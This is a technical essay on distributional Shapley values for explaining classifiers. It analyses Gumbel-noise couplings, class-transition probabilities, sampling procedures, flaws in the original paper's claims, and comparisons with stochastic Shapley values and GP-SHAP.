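| k | Class | Without feature, e^β | With feature, e^α | w_k | A_k | B_k | D_k | C_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.462 |
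| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.923 |

Here c₁ = 1.5/(2.5 × 1.3) and c₂ = 0.6/(1.3 × 1.0), both of which are about 0.462. The probability of a flip from class 1 to class 3 is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.923 = 0.231. Flips from class 1 to class 2 have probability 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.462 = 0.069, and flips from class 2 to class 3 have probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.462 = 0.069. Back in the original numbering, the joint table is:

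| | Class 1 without | Class 2 without | Class 3 without | Total with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 with | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Class 2 with | 0.069 | 0.231 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Class 3 with | 0.231 | 0.069 | 0.200 | 0.5 |
| Total without | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |

Each row adds up to the probability of a class with the feature, and each column adds up to the probability of a class without it. The probabilities of the three flips add up to 0.369, which is the probability of change ι.

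The net change in a class's probability is the probability of flipping into it minus the probability of flipping out of it. Class 1 loses 0.231 + 0.069 = 0.3, and class 3 gains the same amount. Class 2 gains 0.069 from class 1 and loses 0.069 to class 3, so its probability stays at 0.3. A Shapley value for class 2 would be zero here, although 13.8% of sampled outcomes either enter or leave that class.

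These flips through class 2 also make ι exceed 0.3, the minimum movement needed to turn one prediction into the other. They come from the Gumbel noise, and sharing noise in another way could produce more of them or none.

### The same calculation in transport economics

Economists published a closed form for these probabilities before Franceschi and colleagues, who do not cite that work and suggest that their own derivation could be of independent interest. In the multinomial logit model, a traveller chooses the mode of transport with the highest utility, where each utility is a score plus a random Gumbel term for everything the economist does not observe. If the train becomes cheaper, the scores change and some travellers switch. De Palma and Kilani (2011), in *Transition choice probabilities and welfare analysis in additive random utility models*, derived the probability of each switch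 for a broad class of such models, with a closed form for the logit. Delle Site, de Palma and Kilani (2021), in *Consumers’ welfare and compensating variation*, credit the first closed form for the logit to a 2005 paper by de Palma and Kilani.

In the economic setting, keeping the Gumbel noise fixed means assuming that a traveller's unobserved tastes are the same before and after the price change. This assumption can be wrong, and Delle Site and his co-authors list several later papers that relax it. A classifier's noise doesn't represent anything comparable, because the model outputs only probabilities and the analyst adds the noise.

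### Computing transition probabilities from sampled orders

A single table describes a feature's contribution to one coalition. The transition probability from s to r is the average of Q(r, s) over coalitions. Franceschi and colleagues estimate it in their image experiments by sampling 1,000 random orders of arrival. The following procedure works for any classifier that returns scores or probabilities:

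1. Choose a baseline, and create an empty d × d table for each feature.
2. Draw a random order of the features. Set every feature to its baseline value and run the model.
3. Restore the real value of the next feature in the order and run the model again. The scores before this step are β, and the scores after it are α.
4. Sort the classes by ν_j = α_j − β_j, compute the C_k, and fill in Q. Put the classes back in their original order and add Q to that feature's table.
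5. Treat α as the new β, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until every feature has its real value.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each new order, then divide every table by the number of orders.

Step 4 restores the original class order because the sorting changes from one coalition to the next, and the program would otherwise add together flips between different classes. A predicted probability of exactly zero also causes a problem, because its logarithm is infinite. The simplest fix is to replace the zero with a tiny positive number.

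The off-diagonal entries of each finished table add up to ι. For each class, the row total minus the column total is the feature's estimated Shapley value for that class's probability. One run therefore provides both kinds of explanation.

Each order requires one model run per feature. The baseline is the same for every order, so it needs only one run in total. For a 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit, with each pixel as a feature, 1,000 orders take about 784,000 runs. An ordinary Shapley sampler that reuses payoffs in the same way needs the same number.

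The formula reduces sampling error as well as computation. If a program instead drew Gumbel noise for each coalition and counted flips, a transition with probability 0.01 would have a standard error of about 0.003 after 1,000 draws, even if every coalition had the same table. With the formula, sampling error comes only from variation between coalitions. Each entry lies between 0 and 1, so its standard error after 1,000 independent orders is at most about 0.016, and Franceschi and colleagues found much smaller errors in their image experiments.

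### Large numbers of classes

With d classes, a distributional value can take d² − d + 1 values, one for each ordered pair of distinct classes and one for no change. There are 7 for three classes and 91 for ten digits. For each pixel, explaining the digit 8 alone involves 18 transitions, nine into 8 and nine out of it, whereas a standard Shapley explanation gives a single value. A classifier with 1,000 classes has 999,001 possible values, and a language model with 50,000 tokens has about 2.5 billion.

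Franceschi and colleagues argue that the extra computation is only polynomial, and small compared with the exponential number of coalitions. That is true if the user enumerates every coalition, but in practice users sample a limited number, and then the size of the tables can become a serious problem. For 1,000 features and 1,000 classes, the tables have a billion entries in total.

Some summaries can be computed without the full table. The probability of change is one minus the sum of the diagonal entries, and the total probability of leaving a class is its probability without the feature minus its diagonal entry. Both take O(d) steps after sorting.

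Otherwise, the user can merge unlikely classes into a single "other" class. For example, keeping the 25 most likely of 1,000 classes and merging the rest leaves 26 classes and 651 possible differences.

Merging classes before applying the formula can give different transition probabilities from merging them afterward. Suppose we merge classes 1 and 3 in the example. If we add their probabilities first, the prediction is 0.7 for the merged class and 0.3 for class 2, both with and without the feature, so the formula gives zero probability of moving between them. If we compute the full table first and then merge, the probability of moving between the merged class and class 2 is 0.069 in each direction. The two methods agree when every class in the merged group has the same ν, because the group then behaves like a single class.

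In either case, flips inside the merged group disappear. The flip from class 1 to class 3 becomes "no change", and ι falls from 0.369 to 0.138 even with the more careful method. A merged explanation can therefore understate how often a feature changes the outcome. A user can avoid this by computing ι from the diagonal before merging. With the formula, merging afterwards takes little computation. Running totals of e^{β_s} and e^{β_s}C_s over the merged classes are enough to compute the probabilities of flips from the group to each remaining class, and similar totals give those for flips in the opposite direction.

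### Models that return only samples

If a model returns a class without its probability, the program has to reset the random seed and count how often the feature changes the class from s to r. With 100 coalitions and 50 seeds, this takes 10,000 calls per feature. If the model returned probabilities, the program could use the formula instead of the seeds and would need only 200 calls for the same coalitions.

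Resetting the seed guarantees the same stream of random numbers, but how those numbers determine the class depends on the model's software. If it adds Gumbel noise to the scores, the counts approach the probabilities in the formula. Many samplers instead compare one uniform number with the cumulative class probabilities. This is just as accurate for each prediction but can produce quite different flips. The two calls must also use the random numbers in the same order. If adding a feature makes the program draw an extra number before sampling the class, the noise no longer matches and spurious flips return.

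### When exact values are possible

How hard it is to compute exact Shapley values depends on the model. Marzouk and colleagues prove that, with a single baseline, computing them takes polynomial time for decision trees, linear regression and ensembles of regression trees. The problem is hard for tree ensembles that classify by majority vote and for the neural networks they study.

Computing a feature's transition probabilities exactly is at least as hard as computing its Shapley values. The feature's Shapley value for the probability of a class is the total probability of transitions into that class minus the total probability of transitions out of it, so it can be calculated directly from the transition probabilities.

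The fast algorithms are harder to adapt to transition probabilities. An ensemble of regression trees adds up the outputs of its trees, so by the linearity axiom an algorithm can handle each tree separately. But whether the predicted class flips depends on the combined scores from all the trees, so they can't be handled separately. The results for linear regression and regression trees also apply to a single numerical output, not the softmax of several outputs.

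A single decision tree with a class distribution at each leaf is an exception. Each coalition sends the input to one leaf without feature i and to one leaf with it. To reach a given pair of leaves, some features must be present and others absent, while the rest make no difference. If m features must be present and h absent, a random order places all m before feature i and all h after it with probability

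m! h! / (m + h + 1)!.

The program computes Q once for each reachable pair of leaves, multiplies it by this probability, and adds up the results. The number of pairs is at most the square of the number of leaves, so computing the exact transition probabilities also takes polynomial time.

For other models, sampling remains the practical choice. Franceschi and colleagues suggest using the improved samplers from *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*. These change only which feature orders the program uses, so the procedure above could use them without changing the formula.

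### Contrastive explanations and the largest transition

People often ask why a model chose one class instead of another, especially after a mistake. The README for the method's code repository, Amazon Science's *Distributional values for XAI*, gives the example of finding the feature that did most to make an input "classified as an airplane rather than a dog". Transition probabilities answer this directly, because features can be ranked by how often each one flips the outcome from dog to airplane.

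Subtracting one class's Shapley value from another's does not give the probability that a feature changes the outcome from one class to the other. In the three-class example, the feature's Shapley value is 0.3 for class 3 and 0 for class 2, a difference of 0.3. But the feature changes the outcome from class 2 to class 3 only 6.9% of the time, because most of class 3's gain comes from class 1.

Franceschi and colleagues propose summarising a single feature by its most likely transition, reporting the two classes involved and the transition's probability, ℓ_mc. However, the shortcut they give for computing ℓ_mc produces a different number. It subtracts each class's diagonal entry from that class's probability without the feature and picks the largest result, which is the highest probability of leaving any one class, whatever the destination. In the example, the most likely transition is from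 class 1 to class 3, with probability 0.231, while the shortcut gives 0.300, the probability of leaving class 1 for either of the others. The larger number supports the claim that the feature moves outcomes away from class 1, but a claim about class 3 in particular must be based on the probability of the individual transition.

Ranking features by transitions in one direction can also mislead, because a feature may cause the opposite transition in other coalitions. Suppose a model has two features, and one of them produces the changes in the example when it joins first and exactly reverses them when it joins second. Its transition probabilities from class 1 to class 3 and from class 3 to class 1 are then both 0.115, so it would rank equally high as a reason for class 3 over class 1 and as a reason for class 1 over class 3. Reporting both directions shows whether a feature consistently favours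 one class or switches the outcome both ways.

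## Which properties hold, and how much depends on the shared noise

The Gumbel rule is one of several exact ways to turn a predicted distribution into a sampled class. Franceschi and colleagues prove five properties of distributional values in Proposition 3.9, and claim in Remark 3.4 that the choice of rule makes no difference. The five properties hold, although two need more careful conditions than the paper states. The remark is wrong, because two exact rules can give the same feature different transition probabilities. With three or more classes, this happens even between commonly used rules.

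### Mean, null features, mixtures and symmetry

The mean of a distributional value is the standard value. For a classifier, each outcome can be written as a list with a 1 for the sampled class and a 0 for every other class. Averaging this list over the noise gives the class probabilities. Averaging the difference between the lists with and without the feature, first over the noise and then over coalitions, therefore gives the feature's Shapley value for each class. For a Gaussian prediction, the same steps give the Shapley value of the mean. Because the average of a difference is always the difference of the averages, the mean of the distributional value is the same under every coupling, which is a joint distribution for two outcomes whose separate distributions are fixed.

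A null feature, one that never changes the outcome, gets the value zero with certainty. Franceschi and colleagues require only that the feature have no effect on any non-empty coalition, but the property also requires that it have no effect on the empty one. Suppose the outcome is 0 with neither of two features and 1 with either or both. Neither feature affects a non-empty coalition, yet each changes the outcome from 0 to 1 when it is added first, so its probability of change ι is 1/2 rather than 0.

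Mixtures of models give mixtures of values. If a program picks model A with probability 0.3 and model B with probability 0.7, the distribution of a feature's value is 0.3 times its distribution in A plus 0.7 times its distribution in B. This property replaces Shapley's linearity axiom, which has no clear meaning for classes because they can't be added or multiplied by numbers.

Franceschi and colleagues recommend the mixture property for explaining probabilistic ensembles, but the property holds only if the program uses the same randomly chosen model with and without the feature. Many ensembles average their members' probabilities instead. Suppose a feature raises a probability from 0.4 to 0.8 in one member and lowers it from 0.6 to 0.3 in another. The average probability rises from 0.5 to 0.55, so the threshold rule gives ι = 0.05 for the ensemble's output. Picking one member at random gives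 ι = 0.35. The mean change in the output is 0.05 in both cases.

Symmetry requires weights that depend only on the size of the coalition, as the Shapley weights do. Two features that have the same effect on every coalition then have the same distributional value. Franceschi and colleagues point out that the Shapley weights are the only ones that guarantee both symmetry and efficiency. Asymmetric Shapley values, which favour some orders of adding features over others, satisfy efficiency but not symmetry.

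### Efficiency needs an average over coalitions

Proposition 3.9 gives a version of Shapley's efficiency axiom for random outcomes. When the noise ε is fixed, every coalition has a definite outcome, so the game is an ordinary one with numerical payoffs. The features' contributions, each averaged over coalitions at that ε, then sum to the total change in the outcome.

In the two-feature classifier with π_∅ = 0.2, π_1 = 0.7, π_2 = 0.4 and π_12 = 0.5, when ε = 0.3 the outcome is 0 with no features and 1 for every other coalition. Each feature changes the outcome only when it arrives first, so its average contribution is 1/2. The two contributions add up to 1, the total change in the outcome.

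The distributional value keeps the coalition random, so at ε = 0.3 each feature's contribution is 0 or 1 with equal probability, rather than a fixed 1/2. If we draw a coalition separately for each feature, the two contributions add up to 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Only a sum of 1 matches the total change. In the XOR game the total change is always 0, but separate draws give a sum of +2 or −2 half the time.

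Using one random order of arrival for all the features solves this. The outcome after one feature arrives is then the outcome before the next one arrives, so the intermediate outcomes cancel and the contributions add up exactly for every draw. However, the definition describes each feature's value separately, so the finished tables don't show which contributions occurred together. The quantity that adds up in Proposition 3.9 is instead the stochastic Shapley value, which is the average over coalitions at a fixed value of the noise.

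### Why Remark 3.4 fails

Franceschi and colleagues argue for Remark 3.4 by substitution. Under any two exact rules g and h, the outcome for coalition S follows the predicted distribution f(x|S), so they replace the outcome with f(x|S). The contribution then becomes f(x|S∪i) − f(x|S) under both rules, and they conclude that the distributional values are equal.

The substitution is invalid because an exact rule guarantees only the distribution of each outcome separately. The distribution of a difference also depends on which outcomes occur together, and that can differ between exact rules.

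The probability that a feature changes the outcome depends on how the shared noise ε determines the outcome. Suppose a binary model gives outcome 1 probability 1/2 both with and without a feature. One rule returns 1{ε ≤ 1/2} in both cases, meaning 1 if ε is at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so the probability of change is 0. Another rule returns 1{ε ≤ 1/2} without the feature and 1{ε > 1/2} with it, so the outcome changes for every value of ε and the probability of change is 1. Both rules give outcome 1 exactly half the time, as the model predicts, and the Shapley value is 0 under both.

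The same thing can happen with Gaussian predictions. Suppose the predicted house price has mean μ and standard deviation 80,000 both with and without some feature. A rule could use μ + 80,000ε without the feature and μ − 80,000ε with it. The feature doesn't change the predicted distribution, but its contribution would have a standard deviation of 160,000.

These rules are arguably contrived, since they treat two identical predictions differently. The paper's definition allows them because g receives the input itself, not just the predicted distribution. Requiring the outcome to depend only on the predicted distribution and the noise would exclude both examples and guarantee that a feature with no effect on any prediction gets zero.

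For binary predictions, the whole distributional value is determined if we also require that raising the probability of outcome 1 never turns a 1 into a 0. Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel (2026), in *Probabilistic Counterfactual Inference for Discrete Outcomes in Gaussian-Process Causal Models*, note that the threshold rule gives the only coupling with this property, and that Gumbel noise gives the same coupling when there are two classes. With three classes, the threshold rule and Gumbel noise no longer give the same coupling.

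### The three-class example under different couplings

The other common way to draw a class is inverse-CDF (cumulative distribution function) sampling, which compares one uniform random number with the cumulative class probabilities. Each class has its own segment of the interval from 0 to 1, and the method draws the class whose segment contains the number. It needs only the predicted distribution and an order for the classes.

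When the prediction moves from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the flips depend heavily on the rule:

| Coupling | Class 1 to 2 | Class 2 to 3 | Class 1 to 3 | All other flips | ι |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible change | 0 | 0 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Gumbel noise | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.231 | 0 | 0.369 |
| Inverse-CDF, order 1, 2, 3 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 | 0 | 0.600 |
| Independent draws | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.250 | 0.160 | 0.710 |

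The net change for each class is the same in every row, so the Shapley values are identical. But the transition probability used to explain why the model chose class 3 rather than class 1 is 0.300 in the first row and 0 in the third.

In the third row, the boundary between classes 1 and 2 moves from 0.5 to 0.2, and the boundary between classes 2 and 3 moves from 0.8 to 0.5. Outcomes between 0.2 and 0.5 flip from class 1 to class 2, and outcomes between 0.5 and 0.8 flip from class 2 to class 3. If the program lists the classes in the order 1, 3, 2, the only flips are from class 1 to class 3, which gives the first row. Reordering the list therefore cuts ι from 0.60 to 0.30. Gumbel noise does not have this problem because it treats all classes alike.

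The effect can be much larger with more classes. Suppose ten digits each have probability 0.1, and a feature moves 0.01 of probability from digit 0 to digit 9. The smallest possible ι is 0.01, and Gumbel noise gives about 0.018. Inverse-CDF sampling in numerical order gives 0.09, because all nine boundaries shift by 0.01.

Gumbel noise and inverse-CDF sampling in any fixed order satisfy all five properties, so Proposition 3.9 cannot determine which of these rules to use. Unlike Shapley's axioms, which determine a unique set of numerical values, these properties allow more than one set of transition probabilities.

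### What the argument for shared noise establishes

Franceschi and colleagues' main argument for shared noise is that independent draws would credit a feature the model ignores. This is a good reason to reject independent draws.

A feature that has no effect on the predicted distribution gets zero whenever the noise is shared and the sampling rule depends only on that distribution. Inverse-CDF sampling also meets these conditions, so this property is not a reason to prefer Gumbel noise. Sharing the noise is not sufficient by itself. A rule that switches from 1{ε ≤ 1/2} to 1{ε > 1/2} when the feature is added uses the same ε both times, but still credits the feature even though the distribution is unchanged.

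In an appendix, Franceschi and colleagues add that the same model, with the same parameters, evaluates every coalition, and that a shared source of randomness represents what stays constant. But the parameters determine the predicted probabilities, not which output is drawn, so a language model with unchanged parameters can answer the same prompt differently on two calls. Fixed parameters are therefore not a reason to prefer one coupling over another.

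The appendix also suggests a weaker assumption for future work, exchangeability, under which the joint distribution of the outcomes stays the same when the coalitions are swapped. Taken literally, this would give every coalition the same predicted distribution, so no feature could affect the prediction. In a workable version, the outcomes would share part of their randomness, and the rest would be drawn separately for each coalition. The separate part would bring back some of the spurious changes that shared noise was meant to remove.

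### Counterfactual stability

The same problem has more serious consequences in causal inference, where a doctor may want to know whether a patient who died would have survived under another treatment. To answer this with a structural causal model, one writes the outcome as a fixed function of the treatment and some noise, infers the noise from what happened, and reuses it with the other treatment. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows that models that give the same outcome probabilities for every treatment can still give different answers about the individual patient.

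Their example has four possible outcomes, with probabilities (0.25, 0.25, 0.3, 0.2) under one action and (0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5) under another. Suppose outcome 2 occurred under the first action. With inverse-CDF sampling, the second action would have led to outcome 3 if the outcomes are ordered 1, 2, 3, 4, and to outcome 4 if they are ordered 1, 2, 4, 3. The first answer is especially odd because the second action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged.

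Oberst and Sontag exclude such answers with a condition called counterfactual stability, which allows outcome i to change to j only if the probability of j has been multiplied by a larger factor than the probability of i. In their example, outcome 2 keeps its probability, outcome 3 falls to five sixths of its earlier probability, and outcome 4 rises by a factor of 2.5. Outcome 2 may therefore stay the same or change to 4, but not to 3. Gumbel noise always satisfies the condition, since it allows a change only to an outcome whose score has risen more than the original outcome's.

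This is the best available argument for the Gumbel rule in distributional values, and Franceschi and colleagues don't use it. It still leaves a lot open. In the three-class example the probabilities change by factors of 0.4, 1 and 2.5, so stability forbids flips into class 1 and out of class 3. Let a be the probability of a flip from class 1 to class 2. Flips from class 2 to class 3 must also have probability a, to keep class 2 at 0.3, which leaves 0.3 − a for flips from class 1 to class 3. Adding these gives

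ι = 0.3 + a,

where a can be anything from 0 to 0.3. The first three rows of the table are the cases a = 0, a = 0.069 and a = 0.3. For this pair of predictions, then, stability allows both the smallest possible change and the inverse-CDF result that is twice as large.

A rule has to be stable for every pair of predictions, which is more demanding. Oberst and Sontag knew of no rule other than Gumbel noise that achieves this for any discrete distribution, but they left open whether one exists. They also stated that no data can distinguish between rules that give the same outcome probabilities. In their experiment, they used the counterfactuals to pick cases for expert review. Among 1,000 simulated sepsis patients, about 10% died but, according to the model, would mostly have lived under a new treatment policy. In one such case, the policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously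 low.

### How far Gumbel noise is from the smallest change

The coupling with the smallest probability of change adds no flips beyond those the two predictions require. However, Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, proved that no single shared-noise rule can achieve this coupling for every pair of predictions over three classes.

The predictions P = (½, ½, 0), Q = (½, 0, ½) and R = (0, ½, ½) show why. Any two of them have one class in common, and to keep changes to a minimum, that class must come up for the same half of the noise values. Let A be the half on which P gives class 1. Then Q also gives class 1 on A, so on the other half P gives class 2 and Q gives class 3. R cannot match both, because it would have to give class 2 and class 3 for the same noise values.

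An analyst could still choose a separate coupling for each pair of predictions. But the proof of efficiency relies on a single rule that assigns an outcome to every coalition at a given value of the noise, and separate couplings don't provide such a rule.

Lorberbom and colleagues also derived a formula that shows how much Gumbel noise adds. If p and q are the predictions without and with a feature, the outcome is class i both times with probability

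1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} max(p_j/p_i, q_j/q_i)).

For class 2 in the three-class example this is 1/(1 + 5/3 + 5/3) = 0.231, the same as the diagonal entry of the joint table. The formula also limits ι. Write m = ½ Σ_j |p_j − q_j| for the smallest possible probability of change. The sum of max(p_j, q_j) over all classes is 1 + m, so the denominator is at most (1 + m)/min(p_i, q_i). Adding up over the classes gives a probability of at least (1 − m)/(1 + m) that nothing changes, and therefore

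ι ≤ 2m/(1 + m).

The Gumbel probability of change is thus never more than twice the minimum. With m = 0.3, the limit is 0.46 and the actual value is 0.369. A user can average m over coalitions with almost no extra computation and report it next to ι. This average does not depend on the coupling, so if it is close to ι, the choice of noise has added little to ι. Individual transitions can still vary between couplings, even when ι does not.

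Lorberbom and colleagues instead trained the sampling rule. It came near the smallest possible change for a given pair of predictions when they trained it on predictions close to that pair, and did about as well as Gumbel noise when they trained it on a wide range of predictions.

### Ordered classes and comparisons of language models

Gumbel noise treats all classes alike, which is a strength when the classes are unordered, such as cats, dogs and aeroplanes, but makes it less suitable for ordered classes such as credit ratings. If classes 1, 2 and 3 are poor, fair and good, inverse-CDF sampling in that order moves 30% of outcomes from poor to fair and 30% from fair to good. Gumbel noise moves 23.1% directly from poor to good. Inverse-CDF sampling gives a larger value of ι, but it moves no outcome by more than one rating.

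Experiments by Lorberbom and colleagues illustrate the trade-off. They gave each class a numerical reward and measured the variance of the difference in reward between the two coupled outcomes. When the reward rose steadily with the class number, inverse-CDF sampling achieved the lowest possible variance, 8.14, against 14.02 for Gumbel noise and 16.51 for independent draws. When the reward went up and down along the order, Gumbel noise had the lowest variance of the three, 0.50, against 0.83 for independent draws and 0.91 for inverse-CDF sampling.

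Sinnott and colleagues tested what happens when an analyst picks the wrong coupling. They simulated data from known mechanisms so they could compute the true counterfactuals. For an ordered outcome that depended on two interacting inputs, the counterfactual error was 0.231 for a method with Gumbel noise and 0.068 for a method designed for ordered classes. Their errors in the predicted class probabilities were much closer, at 0.078 and 0.045. With more training data, the Gumbel method's predictions kept improving, but its counterfactual error levelled off at 0.21 to 0.24.

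The researchers built a true mechanism into these simulations. A classifier's predictions have no such mechanism, so no experiment could show that the Gumbel transitions are right or wrong. In both cases, accurate probabilities are no evidence for a particular coupling. The analyst has to choose a coupling based on what the classes mean and report that choice.

The choice of shared noise also matters when comparing language models. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, a 2025 paper on letting different models sample with the same randomness, shows that coupled and ordinary sampling can rank more than two models differently in pairwise comparisons, even with unlimited samples. Like ι, a win rate depends on which answers occur together. Suppose models A and B each give answers that score 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. They always tie under one coupling, but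 under another B scores 2 when A scores 1, 3 when A scores 2, and 1 when A scores 3, so B wins two comparisons out of three.

### What counts as a flip

Franceschi and colleagues describe a transition probability as the chance that a feature makes the model's prediction flip from one class to another. In their method, a flip is a change in the sampled label when both predictions use the same random draw. Most people would understand a flipped prediction as a change in the most probable class, but either change can occur without the other.

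As the binary case showed, the sampled label can change while the most likely class stays the same. Conversely, when a class's probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51 in a two-class prediction, the most likely class changes, but the sampled label changes in only 2% of draws.

A user also cannot observe flips by running the model once with the feature and once without it, because two ordinary runs use separate noise. If a feature raises the probability of one of two classes from 0.7 to 0.9, the sampled label changes 20% of the time under a shared draw. With separate draws, the labels differ 34% of the time, including cases where the label moves away from the class that became more likely.

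To explain the most likely class, or a decision based on a cut-off, the user can make that class or decision the payoff. Suppose a bank approves a loan whenever the two-feature classifier gives a repayment probability above 0.45. The probabilities 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5 then become reject, approve, reject and approve. Feature 1 turns a rejection into an approval whether it is added first or second, so its probability of change is 1. Adding feature 2 never changes the decision, so its probability of change is 0. With sampled outcomes, the probability of change is 0.3 for feature 1 and 0.2 for feature 2.

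This payoff gives every coalition a definite label without any noise, so the result doesn't depend on a coupling. However, the explanation ignores any change that stays on one side of the cut-off, such as a rise from 0.5 to 0.95.

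## Comparison with other Shapley-style methods for distributions

A distributional value is random because the outcome depends on noise and the feature joins a random coalition. Stochastic Shapley values average over coalitions, so only the noise makes them random. Shapley compositions and entropy games don't use random outcomes. Shapley compositions explain ratios between the predicted probabilities, and entropy games explain the uncertainty of the prediction.

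### Stochastic Shapley values

Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023), in *Explaining the Uncertain*, brought the stochastic Shapley value from game theory to feature attribution. Each coalition's payoff ν(S) is a random number, and feature i receives

φ_i(ν) = Σ_S p^i(S) [ν(S∪i) − ν(S)],

where p^i(S) are the Shapley weights. This is the ordinary formula, but the terms are random and so is their sum. It describes how uncertain a feature's average contribution is when the payoffs are uncertain.

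Chau and his co-authors prove that no other rule satisfies symmetry, efficiency and linearity when the equalities must hold for every draw, not just on average. Their efficiency axiom also implies that a null feature's value is zero, because it applies to any group of features that determines all the payoffs, and adding a null feature to such a group leaves the total unchanged. The axioms assume that the empty coalition has a constant payoff. If that payoff is random, the values add up to the full coalition's payoff minus the empty coalition's.

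With the same noise, the stochastic Shapley value is the distributional value averaged over coalitions. In the two-feature classifier with π_∅ = 0.2, π_1 = 0.7, π_2 = 0.4 and π_12 = 0.5, the averages depend on the noise ε as follows:

| Range of ε | Probability | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total change in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
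| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the two features' values add up to the total change. The means are 0.3 and 0, the same as the standard Shapley values. The variances are 0.11 and 0.10, about half the distributional values' variances of 0.21 and 0.20.

Averaging removes the variation between coalitions at a given value of the noise. The variances are related by

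Var(ξ_i) = Var(φ_i(ν)) + E[variance of ξ_i between coalitions at fixed ε].

The last term is 0.10 for both features. For feature 2, it comes from values of ε at which the feature changes the outcome in only one of the two orders of arrival.

In the XOR game, each feature's two possible changes cancel regardless of the noise, so the stochastic Shapley value is zero with no variance, while the distributional value has a variance of 1. Making only the payoffs random therefore does not fix the cancellation that Franceschi and colleagues object to, because the coalition must be kept random too.

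Averaging also causes problems when the outcomes are classes. Suppose that, for some value of the noise, a feature changes class 1 to class 3 if it arrives first and class 3 to class 2 if it arrives second. If we write each class as a one-hot vector, the average contribution is −1/2 for class 1, +1/2 for class 2 and 0 for class 3. This looks like half a transition from class 1 to class 2, which the feature never causes. Stochastic Shapley values are better suited to numerical predictions, where an average change is meaningful and users may need the contributions to add up for every draw of the noise.

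### Variance of a contribution and contribution to variance

Chau and colleagues prove that the variance of a feature's stochastic Shapley value generally differs from the feature's share of the prediction's variance. To find the share, we take the variance of each coalition's payoff and compute ordinary Shapley values from these variances. For the binary classifier, the variances π_S(1 − π_S) are 0.16, 0.21, 0.24 and 0.25 for the empty coalition, feature 1, feature 2 and both features. Feature 1's share is therefore 0.03 and feature 2's is 0.06, whereas their stochastic Shapley values have variances of 0.11 and 0.10.

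Unlike the variance of a contribution, a share of variance can also be negative, because a feature may make the prediction more precise. Users need the share of variance to understand why a prediction is uncertain, and the variance of the contribution to judge how far to trust a feature's attribution.

The exact formula for the variance of φ_i(ν) sums over every pair of coalitions S and S′, with weight p^i(S)p^i(S′) on

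Cov(ν(S∪i), ν(S′∪i)) − Cov(ν(S∪i), ν(S′)) − Cov(ν(S), ν(S′∪i)) + Cov(ν(S), ν(S′)).

The covariances matter because the payoffs of different coalitions tend to rise and fall together. If the four payoffs in the binary example were independent, both features' values would have a variance of 0.215 instead of 0.11 and 0.10.

### Gaussian processes and the claim about independence

Chau and colleagues developed this approach for Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Training data make poorly fitting functions unlikely, and the resulting distribution is called the posterior. Its randomness represents uncertainty about the function, which more data can reduce. In the loan example, by contrast, the noise represents chance in the outcome.

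For any single function f, the payoff of coalition S is the average of f(X) over inputs that share the known feature values, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. This gives an ordinary game with ordinary SHAP values. A user could draw many functions from the posterior and explain each one separately, but Chau and colleagues consider that computationally expensive. Their algorithm, GP-SHAP, instead uses the fact that weighted sums of jointly Gaussian variables are also Gaussian. If v is the list of payoffs for all 2ⁿ coalitions, the features' values have the joint distribution

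φ ~ N(A E[v], A V[v] Aᵀ).

The matrix A holds the weights that turn a list of payoffs into n Shapley values, and V[v] contains the covariance of every pair of payoffs. The result includes both the variances of the features' attributions and the covariances between them. BayesGP-SHAP extends this to include the uncertainty from evaluating only a sample of coalitions.

Franceschi and colleagues name two differences between GP-SHAP and their own method. They are right that GP-SHAP sums over coalitions, but wrong that it assumes independent payoffs. Both formulas above contain covariances between coalitions, which Chau and colleagues derive from the posterior. The payoffs are dependent because the same random function determines all of them, much as the same draw of ε determines all the outcomes in a distributional value.

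The methods differ mainly in where the dependence between the two predictions comes from. A classifier predicts only the separate distributions, so the analyst has to choose a coupling. A Gaussian process already specifies the joint distribution of its values at any two inputs. Suppose it predicts a house price with the same mean and a standard deviation of 80,000 with and without some feature, and the two predictions have a correlation of 0.5. Their difference then has a standard deviation of 80,000, which reflects the model's uncertainty about the feature's effect. The Gaussian distributional value uses the same ε for both predictions, which amounts to a correlation of 1, so it gives a difference of zero.

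That zero correctly describes how the predicted distribution changes, but it doesn't show the model's uncertainty about the feature's effect. When a single baseline supplies the absent values, a feature that the Gaussian process truly ignores also gets zero under GP-SHAP's dependence, because the function values with and without the feature are identical. Preventing spurious contributions from ignored features therefore doesn't require replacing the model's own correlations.

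### A faster algorithm for additive Gaussian processes

Exact stochastic Shapley values normally require payoffs for all 2ⁿ coalitions, which is already more than a million for 20 features. Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, reduce this to a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of features. Their method works for models that write the function as a sum of separate effects,

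f(x) = Σ_T f_T(x_T),

with one term f_T for each group of features T. FANOVA stands for functional analysis of variance, a decomposition in which every term except the constant averages to zero and different terms are uncorrelated across inputs. These constraints make the decomposition unique.

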